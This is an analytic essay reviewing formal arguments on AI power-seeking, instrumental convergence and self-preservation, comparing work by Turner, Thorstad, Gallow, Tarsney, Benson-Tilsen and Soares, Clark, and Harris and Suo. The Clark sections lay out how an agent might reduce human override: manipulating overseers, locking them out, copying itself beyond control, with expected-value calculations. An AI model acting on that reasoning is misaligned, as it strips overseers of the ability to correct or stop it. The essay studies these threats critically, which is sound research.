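Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, which gives 12 rewards to assign. The highest is in Dreamland in 9 of every 12 permutations, so by the same method of counting, Dreamland is the better choice in three quarters of them. If we accept this conclusion, we could easily make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

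We could also answer that a sophisticated agent would see the nine states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but he thinks it undermines the original argument. If nine ways of counting sheep are worth no more to an agent than a single shutdown state, then we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

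The first option is hard to believe. An agent that wants paperclips finds none in Dreamland, however many states the network has. A defender of the theorems would do better to accept that agents would treat the nine states alike, and to count something other than states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they permute the values of items such as keys and swords instead of the values of whole game screens. Dreamland then has no advantage, because none of its nine states contains any items. If every item has some positive value and the agent can collect one elsewhere, it will stay out of Dreamland and avoid shutdown for the same reason.

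With this reply, the conclusion depends on an added assumption about what agents care about. A modeller who permutes the values of keys and swords assumes that the agent wants objects and can get them only by staying active. That assumption doesn't follow from the mathematics, though it may well be reasonable for many goals that people would want an AI to have. A different list of features, such as one that included peace and quiet, would give a different count.

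### Permuted goals and actual agents

The third objection is that facts about permutations are little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. Thorstad calls this the "motivational inertness" of permuted goals. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with a lower number would produce an agent that prefers to keep going, but that possibility doesn't affect the original agent, which acts on the values it has.

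He thinks the theorem is most naturally read as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down could easily have had one of the permuted goals instead if its designers had built or trained it slightly differently, so we should expect many agents to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob, blackmail or murder her, which he values at −100, −150 and −500. These four values have 24 permutations, like the robot's rewards, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that he came close to being a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would rapidly increase the number of permutations that rank a crime highest, but would hardly change the chance that he turned out to be a criminal.

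Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They expected an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information". They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies in an earlier version of his paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that somebody has to argue for this difficulty. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

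The work on retargetability makes the permutations less remote than Thorstad suggests. The reward function is an input to training, so engineers could enter a permuted version of it, whereas nobody can permute Thorstad's genes and upbringing. But likely mistakes don't look like random permutations. Permutation counting gives the same weight to rewarding a kitchen that looks clean as to swapping the rewards for cleaning the kitchen and burning it down, even though an engineer who wants a clean kitchen may accidentally do the first and is very unlikely to do the second.

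Even if the vast majority of possible goals favor seeking power, a modest amount of well-aimed selection can pick out one that doesn't. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one state among a million, and modern training supplies far more information than that. The theorem doesn't show whether this information leads to the right goals, because it doesn't describe how an agent acquires its goals. Krakovna and Kramár have since adapted the approach to agents that learn their goals in training.

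Thorstad expects learning to help, arguing that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. But in his thesis, Turner distinguishes knowing what people want from wanting to do it, and an agent could reach Thorstad's conclusion without being motivated to act on it. In his earlier version, Thorstad recognises this distinction and puts the burden of proof on those who predict that the motivation will be missing. That seems a fair reply to the theorem, but it isn't evidence that the motivation will be present.

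### Turner's later reservations

Turner has become one of the sharper critics of how people use these results. His doubts began with the word "reward". In reinforcement learning, the training method the theorems seem to describe, reward is a signal that engineers use to adjust a neural network. A network rewarded for some behaviour may learn to pursue something else, or may not be pursuing rewards at all. The optimal policy for a reward function is therefore a poor guide to what a network trained on it will do. The paper on retargetability already includes a footnote saying this.

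Turner writes on his website that the original paper makes this mistake "super strongly", and that he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. He prefers the paper on retargetability because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. One critic had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. In a discussion on LessWrong, Turner told the critic that this was right and that not listening had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems offer something interesting about agents that plan with their own utility function.

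Turner (2024) was harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he attacks a related argument about deceptive AI systems, which behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. According to that argument, many more possible goals would lead a system to deceive its developers than to be honest, so training will probably produce a deceiver. Turner holds that this count provides approximately no evidence. Similar reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on any problem they haven't seen before, because most functions that fit their training examples give wrong answers elsewhere, yet trained networks often generalise well. In a footnote he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them, meaning the two with the theorems. He also regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving such results under the influence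 of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward.

His essay is narrower than that footnote suggests. It covers systems trained mainly to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback, and it explicitly excludes systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. He still worried that people would turn AI models into agents and instruct them to carry out large-scale projects.

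## What would an agent with randomly drawn goals do?

The power-seeking theorems compare each goal with its own permutations. Another way to define "most goals" is to draw a goal at random from a probability distribution and ask what an agent with that goal would probably do. Gallow and Tarsney both take this approach, assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goals. Gallow finds little support for Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. Much of their disagreement comes from how they divide the future into outcomes.

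### Gallow's random goals

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. As before, D(W) measures how well a world W satisfies its goal. Each world is a complete history, and in some of them Sia dies early or never exists. Gallow represents our ignorance of the goal with three assumptions:

- Every world has the same expected value, so we have no reason to think Sia will like one world better than another.
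- The distribution of each world's value is symmetric around that expected value. A world is as likely to beat it by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount.
- The values of different worlds are independent. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

He counts an act as a convergent means if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n available acts. This is a low bar, since an act with a 2 per cent chance would pass if there were 100 acts.

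The results also depend on how much detail a world contains. Two different acts can lead to the same world in a small-world decision, but not in a grand-world decision, where the description of each world includes which act Sia chose or the immediate effects of choosing it. Suppose Sia wants to calculate digits of pi and is considering pausing to turn humanity into raw materials. A small-world model might describe the outcomes only by the number of digits calculated, while a grand-world model allows Sia to dislike the interruption itself. Gallow prefers grand-world decisions because real agents face them, and because we shouldn't assume from the start that Sia doesn't mind interrupting its calculations.

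In a grand-world decision, infinitely many goals favour each available act. For example, one goal assigns 1 to every world in which Sia performs that act and 0 to all others. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. Neither result refutes instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what agents will probably do.

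### Single choices

Gallow's central result is that a randomly drawn goal is just as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. The difference between the expected utilities of acts A and B is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × D(W)

Subtracting the expected value from each D(W) doesn't change this difference. Each D(W) is then equally likely to be a given amount above or below zero. Because the values are independent, the sum has the same symmetry. A is favoured when the sum is positive and B when it is negative, so each is equally likely to be favoured. This holds for small worlds too.

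Suppose the coffee robot cares only about whether the coffee arrives, and locking its off switch makes this more likely. If its goal is drawn at random, the robot is as likely to want the coffee not to arrive as to want it to arrive, so half of the possible goals give it a reason to lock the switch and half give it a reason to leave the switch alone. The original example suggested that the robot would protect itself partly because we already knew that it wanted to deliver coffee.

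With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow shows this by adding the assumption that all the values come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If σ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread, the standard deviation of A's expected utility is

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The square root equals 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an act that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. Suppose an agent can choose between one act of the first kind and two of the second, and no two acts can lead to the same world. The certain act is best for about 37 per cent of goals, and each of the others for about 32 per cent, because averaging the values of two worlds tends to produce a middling value, which is less likely to be the highest of the three. For the same reason, the certain act is also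 the most likely to be the worst.

Gallow therefore finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He doesn't think this bias favours survival, because a novel and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by staying alive. A reader of his draft suggested that the bias would favour getting rid of other agents, since the world would be easier to predict without them. Gallow replied that trying to do so might be very unpredictable, because success would depend on how people responded. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

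### Plans with several steps

Self-preservation is useful mainly because of what it lets an agent do later, so single choices are a poor test of it. Gallow considers two theories of how an agent should make a series of choices. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best first step given those predictions. He finds that both kinds of agent tend to favour first steps that leave more choices open, other things being equal.

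In one example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's prize and face the same choice again. Only one plan takes the prize on the first day, and all the others start with waiting. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia will probably wait.

By the same reasoning, Sia is biased towards keeping its goal. Suppose it can keep its goal and choose later between prizes a and b, or adopt a new goal that will make it choose a. If Sia cares only about the prizes, it will prefer b under half of the possible goals, and so should keep its present goal. Under the other half, it is indifferent between keeping and changing its goal. In a grand-world version, Sia may also care about the change itself, so there are three relevant worlds: keeping its goal and getting a, keeping its goal and getting b, and changing its goal and getting a. Sia should change its goal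 only if it values the third world most. When the three values come from the same distribution, this is true for one third of possible goals, and Sia should keep its goal under the other two thirds.

Gallow doesn't claim that this happens in every decision. If Sia's only goal is to press a button, and pressing it would give Sia a different goal, Sia does best by pressing it. His calculation also assumes that Sia judges the future by its present goal, which *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes.

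Gallow uses Russian roulette to distinguish a preference for later choices from a preference for survival. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, and all the others start with a round of roulette, so Gallow concludes that Sia will probably play.

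A short version with at most two rounds has five possible endings: Sia stops at once, dies in the first round, survives it and stops, dies in the second round, or survives both. If the values of these endings are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, we calculate that playing the first round is the better choice for about 64 per cent of goals.

This result depends on the safe option ending Sia's choices and the dangerous one prolonging them, which is unusual. In most situations, an agent can go on making choices if and only if it escapes destruction. Russian roulette therefore shows that keeping options open doesn't always mean staying alive, but it is weak evidence against the claim that the two usually go together.

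### One plan against nine

A reader of the draft of Gallow's paper *Instrumental Convergence?* asked whether practically every goal except suicide benefits from self-preservation. Gallow answered that there are infinitely many exceptions. He added that, given any self-preserving plan and any other plan, a random goal is equally likely to favour either.

That answer is true, but it doesn't settle which first step is best. Suppose Sia has ten plans whose results are certain, and their values are independent draws from the same distribution. One plan is to shut down now, and the other nine keep Sia running. Any plan beats any other for half of all goals, but shutting down is best only if it beats all nine alternatives, which happens for one goal in ten. Continuing is therefore optimal for 90 per cent of random goals.

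Another commenter on the draft raised the same problem about technology, with a model in which most random goals seemed to favour improving technology early on. Gallow replied that two biases have opposite effects. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, which makes that step more likely. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely to be the best. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's model. The commenter answered that almost all of the best plans could begin with improving technology, even though a random goal is equally likely to favour either of any two plans.

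Gallow's uncertainty is reasonable for technology, because an agent still has many possible plans if it doesn't improve its tools. It is harder to defend for a shutdown that leaves the agent only one plan. Gallow's central result implies that such a shutdown is the best choice for at most half of random goals, because it has to be better than every continuing plan, and it is better than any given one only half the time. If each of the nine continuing plans led with equal probability to any of four worlds of its own, and the values were normally distributed, shutting down would be best for about 24 per cent of goals instead of 10 per cent. Making the continuing plans still more uncertain could bring the figure close to the 50 per cent limit.

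Gallow therefore goes too far when he says we shouldn't give better than even odds to Sia making choices that promote its own survival. In the ten-plan case we should give it better than even odds, at least for the first step, although some of the nine plans might end in self-destruction later. His final verdict, which is more careful, is that for most items on Bostrom's list "there are decisions" in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. Bostrom could accept this, because he claimed only that his instrumental goals are useful in a wide range of situations. To show that such decisions are common, Gallow would need a way to assign probabilities to decisions, and he says he doesn't have one.

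### Whether similar worlds should have similar values

Several commenters objected to Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. If we learn that the coffee robot, in a grand-world decision, places a very high value on delivering coffee after locking its switch, then under this assumption we can infer nothing about how it values delivering coffee without locking the switch. But a robot that wants coffee delivered should value both worlds for the same reason. Assuming independence ignores the features that worlds share, which removes much of the difference between a means and an end, since locking the switch may matter as much to the robot as the coffee does.

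The case for continuing can weaken if we allow similar worlds to have similar values. Suppose Sia cares so little about the differences between the nine continuing plans that they all have nearly the same value. They then count as roughly one plan, and the share of goals that favour continuing falls from 90 per cent to about 50 per cent. Thorstad's Dreamland raised the same point about nine ways of counting sheep.

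Allowing for similarity can also strengthen the case for power. In the technology commenter's model, an agent has a million steps to adjust a world described by 1,000 numbers. The commenter expected the vast majority of random goals to favour better technology, because it would give the agent more control over the world's future state. After Gallow's reply, the commenter made the world predictable and kept the number of available actions constant, so that neither of the competing biases would apply. In this simplified model, the agent can change a number by 0.01 at each step, or spend one step improving its technology and then make changes of 0.1. The commenter thought this made the advantage of better technology clear.

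A smaller example shows why this depends on similarity. Suppose the agent can reach three places close together without better technology, or three other places far apart with it. If all six values are independent and come from the same distribution, each set contains the best place for half of the goals. If instead the three nearby places always have almost the same value, and the distant places' values are still independent, the nearby places count as roughly one place, so better technology is the better choice for three quarters of goals. The commenter conceded that his result would depend "a little" on the distribution of goals, but in this example the preference for better technology depends entirely on that distribution.

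Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find, and said he had tried to be charitable to Bostrom's thesis. He invited anyone who disliked it to propose another. The challenge is fair, because people who make claims about most goals rarely specify a distribution. But proposing one requires deciding which worlds an unknown agent would regard as similar, and that already assumes something about what the agent cares about.

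### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney doesn't assume that values are independent. He considers a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and he requires three things of a randomly drawn utility function:

- The distribution it comes from is symmetric. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any of its permutations, which is a different condition from Gallow's symmetry around an expected value.
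- The distribution is regular. It gives some positive probability to every region of the goal space that has a non-zero volume, so it doesn't rule out any kind of goal in advance.
- The function is almost surely non-uniform. There is zero probability that the agent values every outcome equally, since such an agent would have no real goal.

Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. Tarsney treats power as the ability to choose from a wider range of lotteries and formalizes this in four ways. The table compares a more powerful position with a less powerful one and gives the result he proves for an agent choosing between them.

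| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
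| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

The result for inclusion holds because an agent can ignore extra lotteries, so having them never makes it worse off, and for some goals one of them will be the best. Under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes does better in the stronger position, because it can take whatever lottery it would have chosen in the weaker position and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

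Permuted inclusion is weaker because relabelling can hide differences that matter to the agent. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. The first option is a lottery that gives them probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the second option contains the first option's lottery plus another. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will still take the first option, and an agent with the opposite preference will take the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to take the second option.

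Gallow remarks that power with no downsides is useful only in the way that birthday candles with no downsides are useful, and we shouldn't expect robots to collect birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but points out that they also show that agents will take risks for power. When one position is more powerful than another in the sense of interiority, any agent with a non-uniform goal will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to reach it.

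### Why survival usually counts as more power

Tarsney applies the same definitions to survival. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent can usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it normally has other options too. A similar argument applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks the argument is weaker for all-purpose resources such as money, because assuming that they help with every possible end requires more idealisation.

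His argument for survival also relies on an idealisation, because it treats the agent being dead and the agent being alive but idle as the same outcome. An agent whose goal is to be shut down would see an important difference between them. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, they are different worlds by definition, so staying alive can't offer the same lottery as destruction. Neither inclusion nor interiority can then hold, which leaves only the permuted versions of power. This is a large part of why the two philosophers reach different conclusions.

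Tarsney's description suits agents that care about things like paperclips or chess wins, because being dead rather than idle usually makes no difference to what they value. Gallow's description suits the claim that an AI could want anything, including to be dead. Someone who uses instrumental convergence to predict the behaviour of a completely unknown agent needs Gallow's description, but the examples that make the thesis persuasive fit Tarsney's.

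The objection about similar worlds affects only some of Tarsney's results. His symmetry condition treats every pair of outcomes alike, so it can't reflect that an agent would probably value nearly identical outcomes almost equally. The two permuted results rely on this condition, but the proofs for inclusion and interiority don't, so they still hold when similar outcomes have similar values.

Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions and might be averse to seeking power. If such agents are possible, no goal is certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so his weaker results might still hold. He leaves a full answer to future work.

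### Choices that power can't rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly. The permuted versions don't cover every case either. Tarsney proves that, under his three conditions, no ranking of all possible situations can reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof works for any number of outcomes, but four are enough to show the idea. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest. It prefers A, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please might assign a utility of 1 to one outcome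 and 0 to the rest. It prefers B, which gives it 1/2, compared with 1/3 from A.

Tarsney's conditions allow one distribution in which almost all agents are close to the first kind, and another in which almost all are close to the second. We therefore can't say which position most agents would choose unless we know more about how they acquire their goals.

This matters much less for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can offer such an agent a higher expected utility, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that most expected-utility maximisers would find it tempting unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would have to give up a great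 deal to seek it. If AI agents instead existed among many others of comparable strength, and seeking power carried serious risks, we could infer relatively little from his results about what they would do.

He doesn't calculate how likely agents would be to seek power in either case, but he remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent doing so is more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be most useful to know how often agents would seek power when they had little chance of succeeding and would be much worse off if they failed.

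### Which outcomes contain unharmed humans

Both models describe outcomes only by how much the agent values them and how probable its acts make them, so neither specifies which outcomes contain unharmed humans. Tarsney points out that, under his definition of power, one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so meek that they would accept any topping the others suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves open when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

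Even for an agent with absolute power, the share of goals that lead to harm depends on how many of the possible outcomes harm humans. Suppose an agent can bring about any of ten outcomes with certainty and without harming anyone along the way. Under Tarsney's symmetry condition, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, leaving ties aside. The agent wants absolute power just as much whether nine of the outcomes harm humans or only one does, but the share of random goals that lead to harm is 90 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

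Thorstad concludes from Gallow's results that arguments from power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what motivates them. The ten outcomes show that the arguments also need assumptions about the world, including what people would lose if the agent got what it wanted.

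## How could self-preservation lead to harm to humans?

An agent doesn't harm anyone just by staying in operation. It could harm people because they hold resources it could use, because they can switch it off or change its goal, or because the machines it runs on need physical conditions in which people can't live. These possibilities rest on different assumptions and can lead to different kinds of harm.

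### People hold useful resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves some simple theorems about when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. The model is about resources rather than survival, but the two are connected because an agent usually has to keep running to use what it takes, and it can use resources to protect itself.

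The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is always in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions use resources and others produce them, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on its plans for another. It cares only about how things end up, and it adds a separate score for each region:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

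Here s_i is the final state of region i, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there. The agent acts in such a region only to raise the scores of other regions.

Suppose people live in a region the agent is indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it produces resources in a region without any permanent loss. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to build them. If a cheap lunch in the humans' region is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, at least one best plan takes resources from that region. If those resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes some.

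An agent that cares a little about the region may also take resources from it. Every best plan does so if the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the region could get.

For example, suppose the humans' region holds 10 units of resources, stripping it uses up 2, and each remaining unit yields one unit of the agent's goal. An indifferent agent gains 8 by stripping the region. An agent that dislikes the damage will spare the region if it counts the damage as a loss of more than 8, and strip it if less. So the more an agent would gain by stripping the region, the more it must dislike the damage for people to be safe.

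The theorems show only that the agent would take something from the region, not that it would strip it. A single solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to showing stripping with an example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of positions that contain 0, 1 or X. At each step, the agent can burn a 0 or a 1 in a region, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently replaces that digit with an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others.

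If the humans' region has no weight, and the other regions start with enough 0s for the agent to work on, every best plan burns all but at most one position in the humans' region. If the region has some weight, every best plan burns its 0s or turns them into 1s, again with at most one exception. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent won't leave the region alone whatever its values are. But every agent in the Bit Universe wants 1s, and none wants to keep a region as it found it. The general model allows such goals, but the example leaves them out, so it doesn't show how common they are.

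### What it would cost to take them

The agent also has to gain more from the resources than it spends on getting them, as Bensinger (2015) notes in *From the MIRI Blog*, a summary of the paper. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth easily meets this condition. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy, or about ten days of sunlight. An agent seeking energy would therefore have more reason to take the land than to consume what lives on it, though people could starve either way.

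Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth's resources would still have value to a powerful agent, even though space contains so many more. They are replying to critics who expect such an agent to ignore people for that reason. In the example above, an agent that already has 1,000 units from the asteroids still gains 8 by stripping the humans' region. The argument applies to goals that always benefit from another unit, but not to an agent that wants 32 paperclips and has already made them.

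The gain of 8 also assumes that people can't fight back. In the model they are part of the scenery, and the agent can work out in advance what every plan will achieve. Suppose instead that the agent's attempt succeeds with probability p, and that people destroy the agent if it fails. If the agent could expect to achieve F units of its goal by leaving people alone, the attempt is worthwhile when

10p − 2 > (1 − p) × F

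If F is 50, the agent needs a chance of success above 87 per cent. If it has 1,000 units in the asteroids to lose, it needs one above 99 per cent. Resources elsewhere can therefore make a risky attempt to take Earth's much less attractive, but they don't remove the motive. An agent that expects people to switch it off tomorrow has almost nothing to lose, so a chance of just over 20 per cent is enough.

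Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes it awkward to represent the agent's own destruction. They also predict that an agent would trade with people as long as it gained more from trade than from force. Their theorems imply serious harm only if we also assume that the agent can take and use much of what people need to live, and that people are too weak to make taking it dangerous for the agent.

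### People can interfere

An agent could have a reason to weaken people even if they owned nothing it needed, because they might stop it or give it a new goal. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". In his view, an agent whose goal differs from ours will benefit from power, and people will be in its way.

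Turner calls a reward function aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent becomes more patient, does what we want. The unaligned category is therefore very broad. It includes reward functions whose only optimal policy is to do nothing, which presumably isn't what people wanted but isn't catastrophic. It also includes ones that give reward for harming people, which do lead to catastrophe, but not because of power-seeking.

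A reader of the post pointed out that Turner's wording is stronger than what he seemed to mean, which is that if pursuing a non-evil goal optimally would be catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. That could be true even if only 10 out of 1,000 unaligned goals were catastrophic. Turner's wording implies that unaligned goals usually are catastrophic, which is the claim needed to show that most goals are harmful. His theorems don't establish this because, as Thorstad objects, avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people.

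*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that pursuing a badly specified objective isn't necessarily catastrophic, and that most published examples are benign. Those benign examples are only weak evidence about powerful agents. In one well-known case, a program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, but it could only play Tetris, so it couldn't have caused a catastrophe whatever its goal was.

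### An incentive against human override

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that people's power to override an agent gives it a reason to reduce that power, and does so without assuming anything about which goals are common. Let X be the agent's expected success if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that people do intervene, and L the expected loss when they do. Then

expected success = X − vL

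Whatever its goal, the agent does better when the probability of intervention, v, is lower, as long as its loss from intervention, L, is positive. If v is 10 per cent and L is 60, the threat of intervention lowers the agent's expected value by 6 units, and halving v would recover 3 of them.

The argument depends heavily on L being positive. Clark considers only goals that don't include human welfare and that require the agent to keep running for some time with its goal unchanged. The agent must also be "settled", meaning it sees no value in people's corrections. An agent that is unsure of its goal might take a shutdown as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and even an agent that is sure of its goal might value overseers who catch its mistakes. In both cases L can be negative, which gives the agent a reason to keep the override working. Clark accepts this exception and grants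 that, under all these conditions, the claim is "nearly analytic", or true almost by definition.

Clark has shown that self-preserving goals of a certain kind give an agent some reason to make human intervention less likely, but concedes that the argument doesn't show how strong that reason is. Hardware failures also threaten almost any long-term goal, and they might be a greater threat than people. If an agent behaved so well that people had little reason to stop it, v could be so low that no countermeasure would be worth the trouble. Clark's argument doesn't use a distribution over goals, so it avoids Gallow's criticism, but it also can't show what fraction of goals would lead to harm.

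### How an agent might respond to the threat

Clark compares four responses. The agent could accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they are less likely to intervene, or remove their ability to intervene. Removing that ability is the most obviously dangerous response, but it has a large drawback for an agent that relies on people for electricity, hardware and maintenance.

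In the example, removing the threat of intervention is worth 6 units. If losing people's support would cost the agent 20, it would end up 14 units worse off even if removal were free and certain to succeed. Now suppose that the agent can almost maintain itself, so that losing people's support costs it only 1 unit and success brings a net gain of 5. The attempt costs 1 unit, and if it fails, people shut the agent down before it achieves anything. Failure then costs the agent the 94 units it could have expected by complying. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is

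0.9 × 5 − 1 − 0.1 × 94 = −5.9

so the agent does better to comply. With a 99 per cent chance it is about +3, and the agent should make the attempt. These numbers are invented, but they show why threats of severe punishment don't deter an agent that is almost certain to win. Clark concludes that people would do better to make success less likely.

The comparison covers only one decision. Clark notes that an agent could first influence its overseers and become more self-sufficient, then try to remove them once that was safer. It could also lock out the few people who control it while everyone else kept supplying its electricity, or copy itself to computers its overseers don't control. Clark compares the agent to employees and companies, which almost never try to remove the people they answer to but do lobby regulators and become "too big to fail". If AI agents behaved similarly, the likely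 harm would be a gradual loss of human control, which wouldn't require anyone to die.

Clark argues that self-preservation could lead an AI to harm humans even if its goal is to increase human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat that goal, but manipulating the AI's overseers might hardly affect it. Clark guesses that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 people, or roughly 2.5 out of every million people. Suppose the goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a loss only to the people manipulated. Even if manipulation destroyed all the welfare of those 20,000, the total would fall by only a few millionths, so a small gain elsewhere could outweigh it. Clark grants that the argument fails if the goal counts people's control over their own affairs as part of everyone's welfare, or forbids manipulation outright.

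Clark tested whether AI systems could reach the basic conclusion themselves by giving eight models from different developers the premises without the paper's terminology. In a first trial, the premises put the override outside the agent's control, and three models answered that the agent therefore couldn't influence it. Clark then reworded the premises to separate people's ability to intervene from their willingness to do so. With the new wording, six of the eight models gave the whole argument in most of their attempts (usually ten per model). A single AI model scored the answers. The result suggests that current models can follow the argument, but it doesn't show that any of them would act on it.

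### Two agents in a maze

None of these arguments measures how far an AI's power would come at people's expense. Harris and Suo (2022) tried to measure this in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, using simulations in which one agent represents a human and another a powerful AI.

They first trained the human agent on many random reward functions, before the AI had learned anything. They then kept the human's policies fixed and trained the AI to do as well as possible against each one, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed in comparison. Finally, they extended Turner's definition of POWER to two agents and calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions the agents could occupy.

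The correlation between the two agents' rewards measures how similar their goals are. It is 1 when the rewards are identical and 0 when they are independent. Harris and Suo compared it with the correlation between the agents' POWER, which is negative when positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

Identical rewards always gave a POWER correlation of 1. With independent rewards on a three-by-three grid, it was about −0.5, so unrelated goals were enough to produce conflict. The POWER correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between rewards reached about 0.2, although this threshold depends heavily on how Harris and Suo blended identical and independent rewards.

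They then moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and kept their rewards independent. In one version the agents could pass through each other and share a cell. In the other they couldn't, so each could block the other's way. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
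| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each had fewer moves when it was next to the other, so both benefited from keeping apart. Far-sighted agents conflicted more, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in that corridor and the AI was two steps from blocking the exit. When Harris and Suo varied γ, this advantage appeared rather suddenly somewhere above 0.9.

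The agents can walk through each other, but they still conflict because each agent's reward depends on where both of them are. The AI can therefore reduce the human's reward just by moving. If the AI and the human each cared only about their own position in the maze, the AI would have no such effect unless one could block the other. Part of the conflict therefore comes from how Harris and Suo assign rewards rather than from competition over scarce resources.

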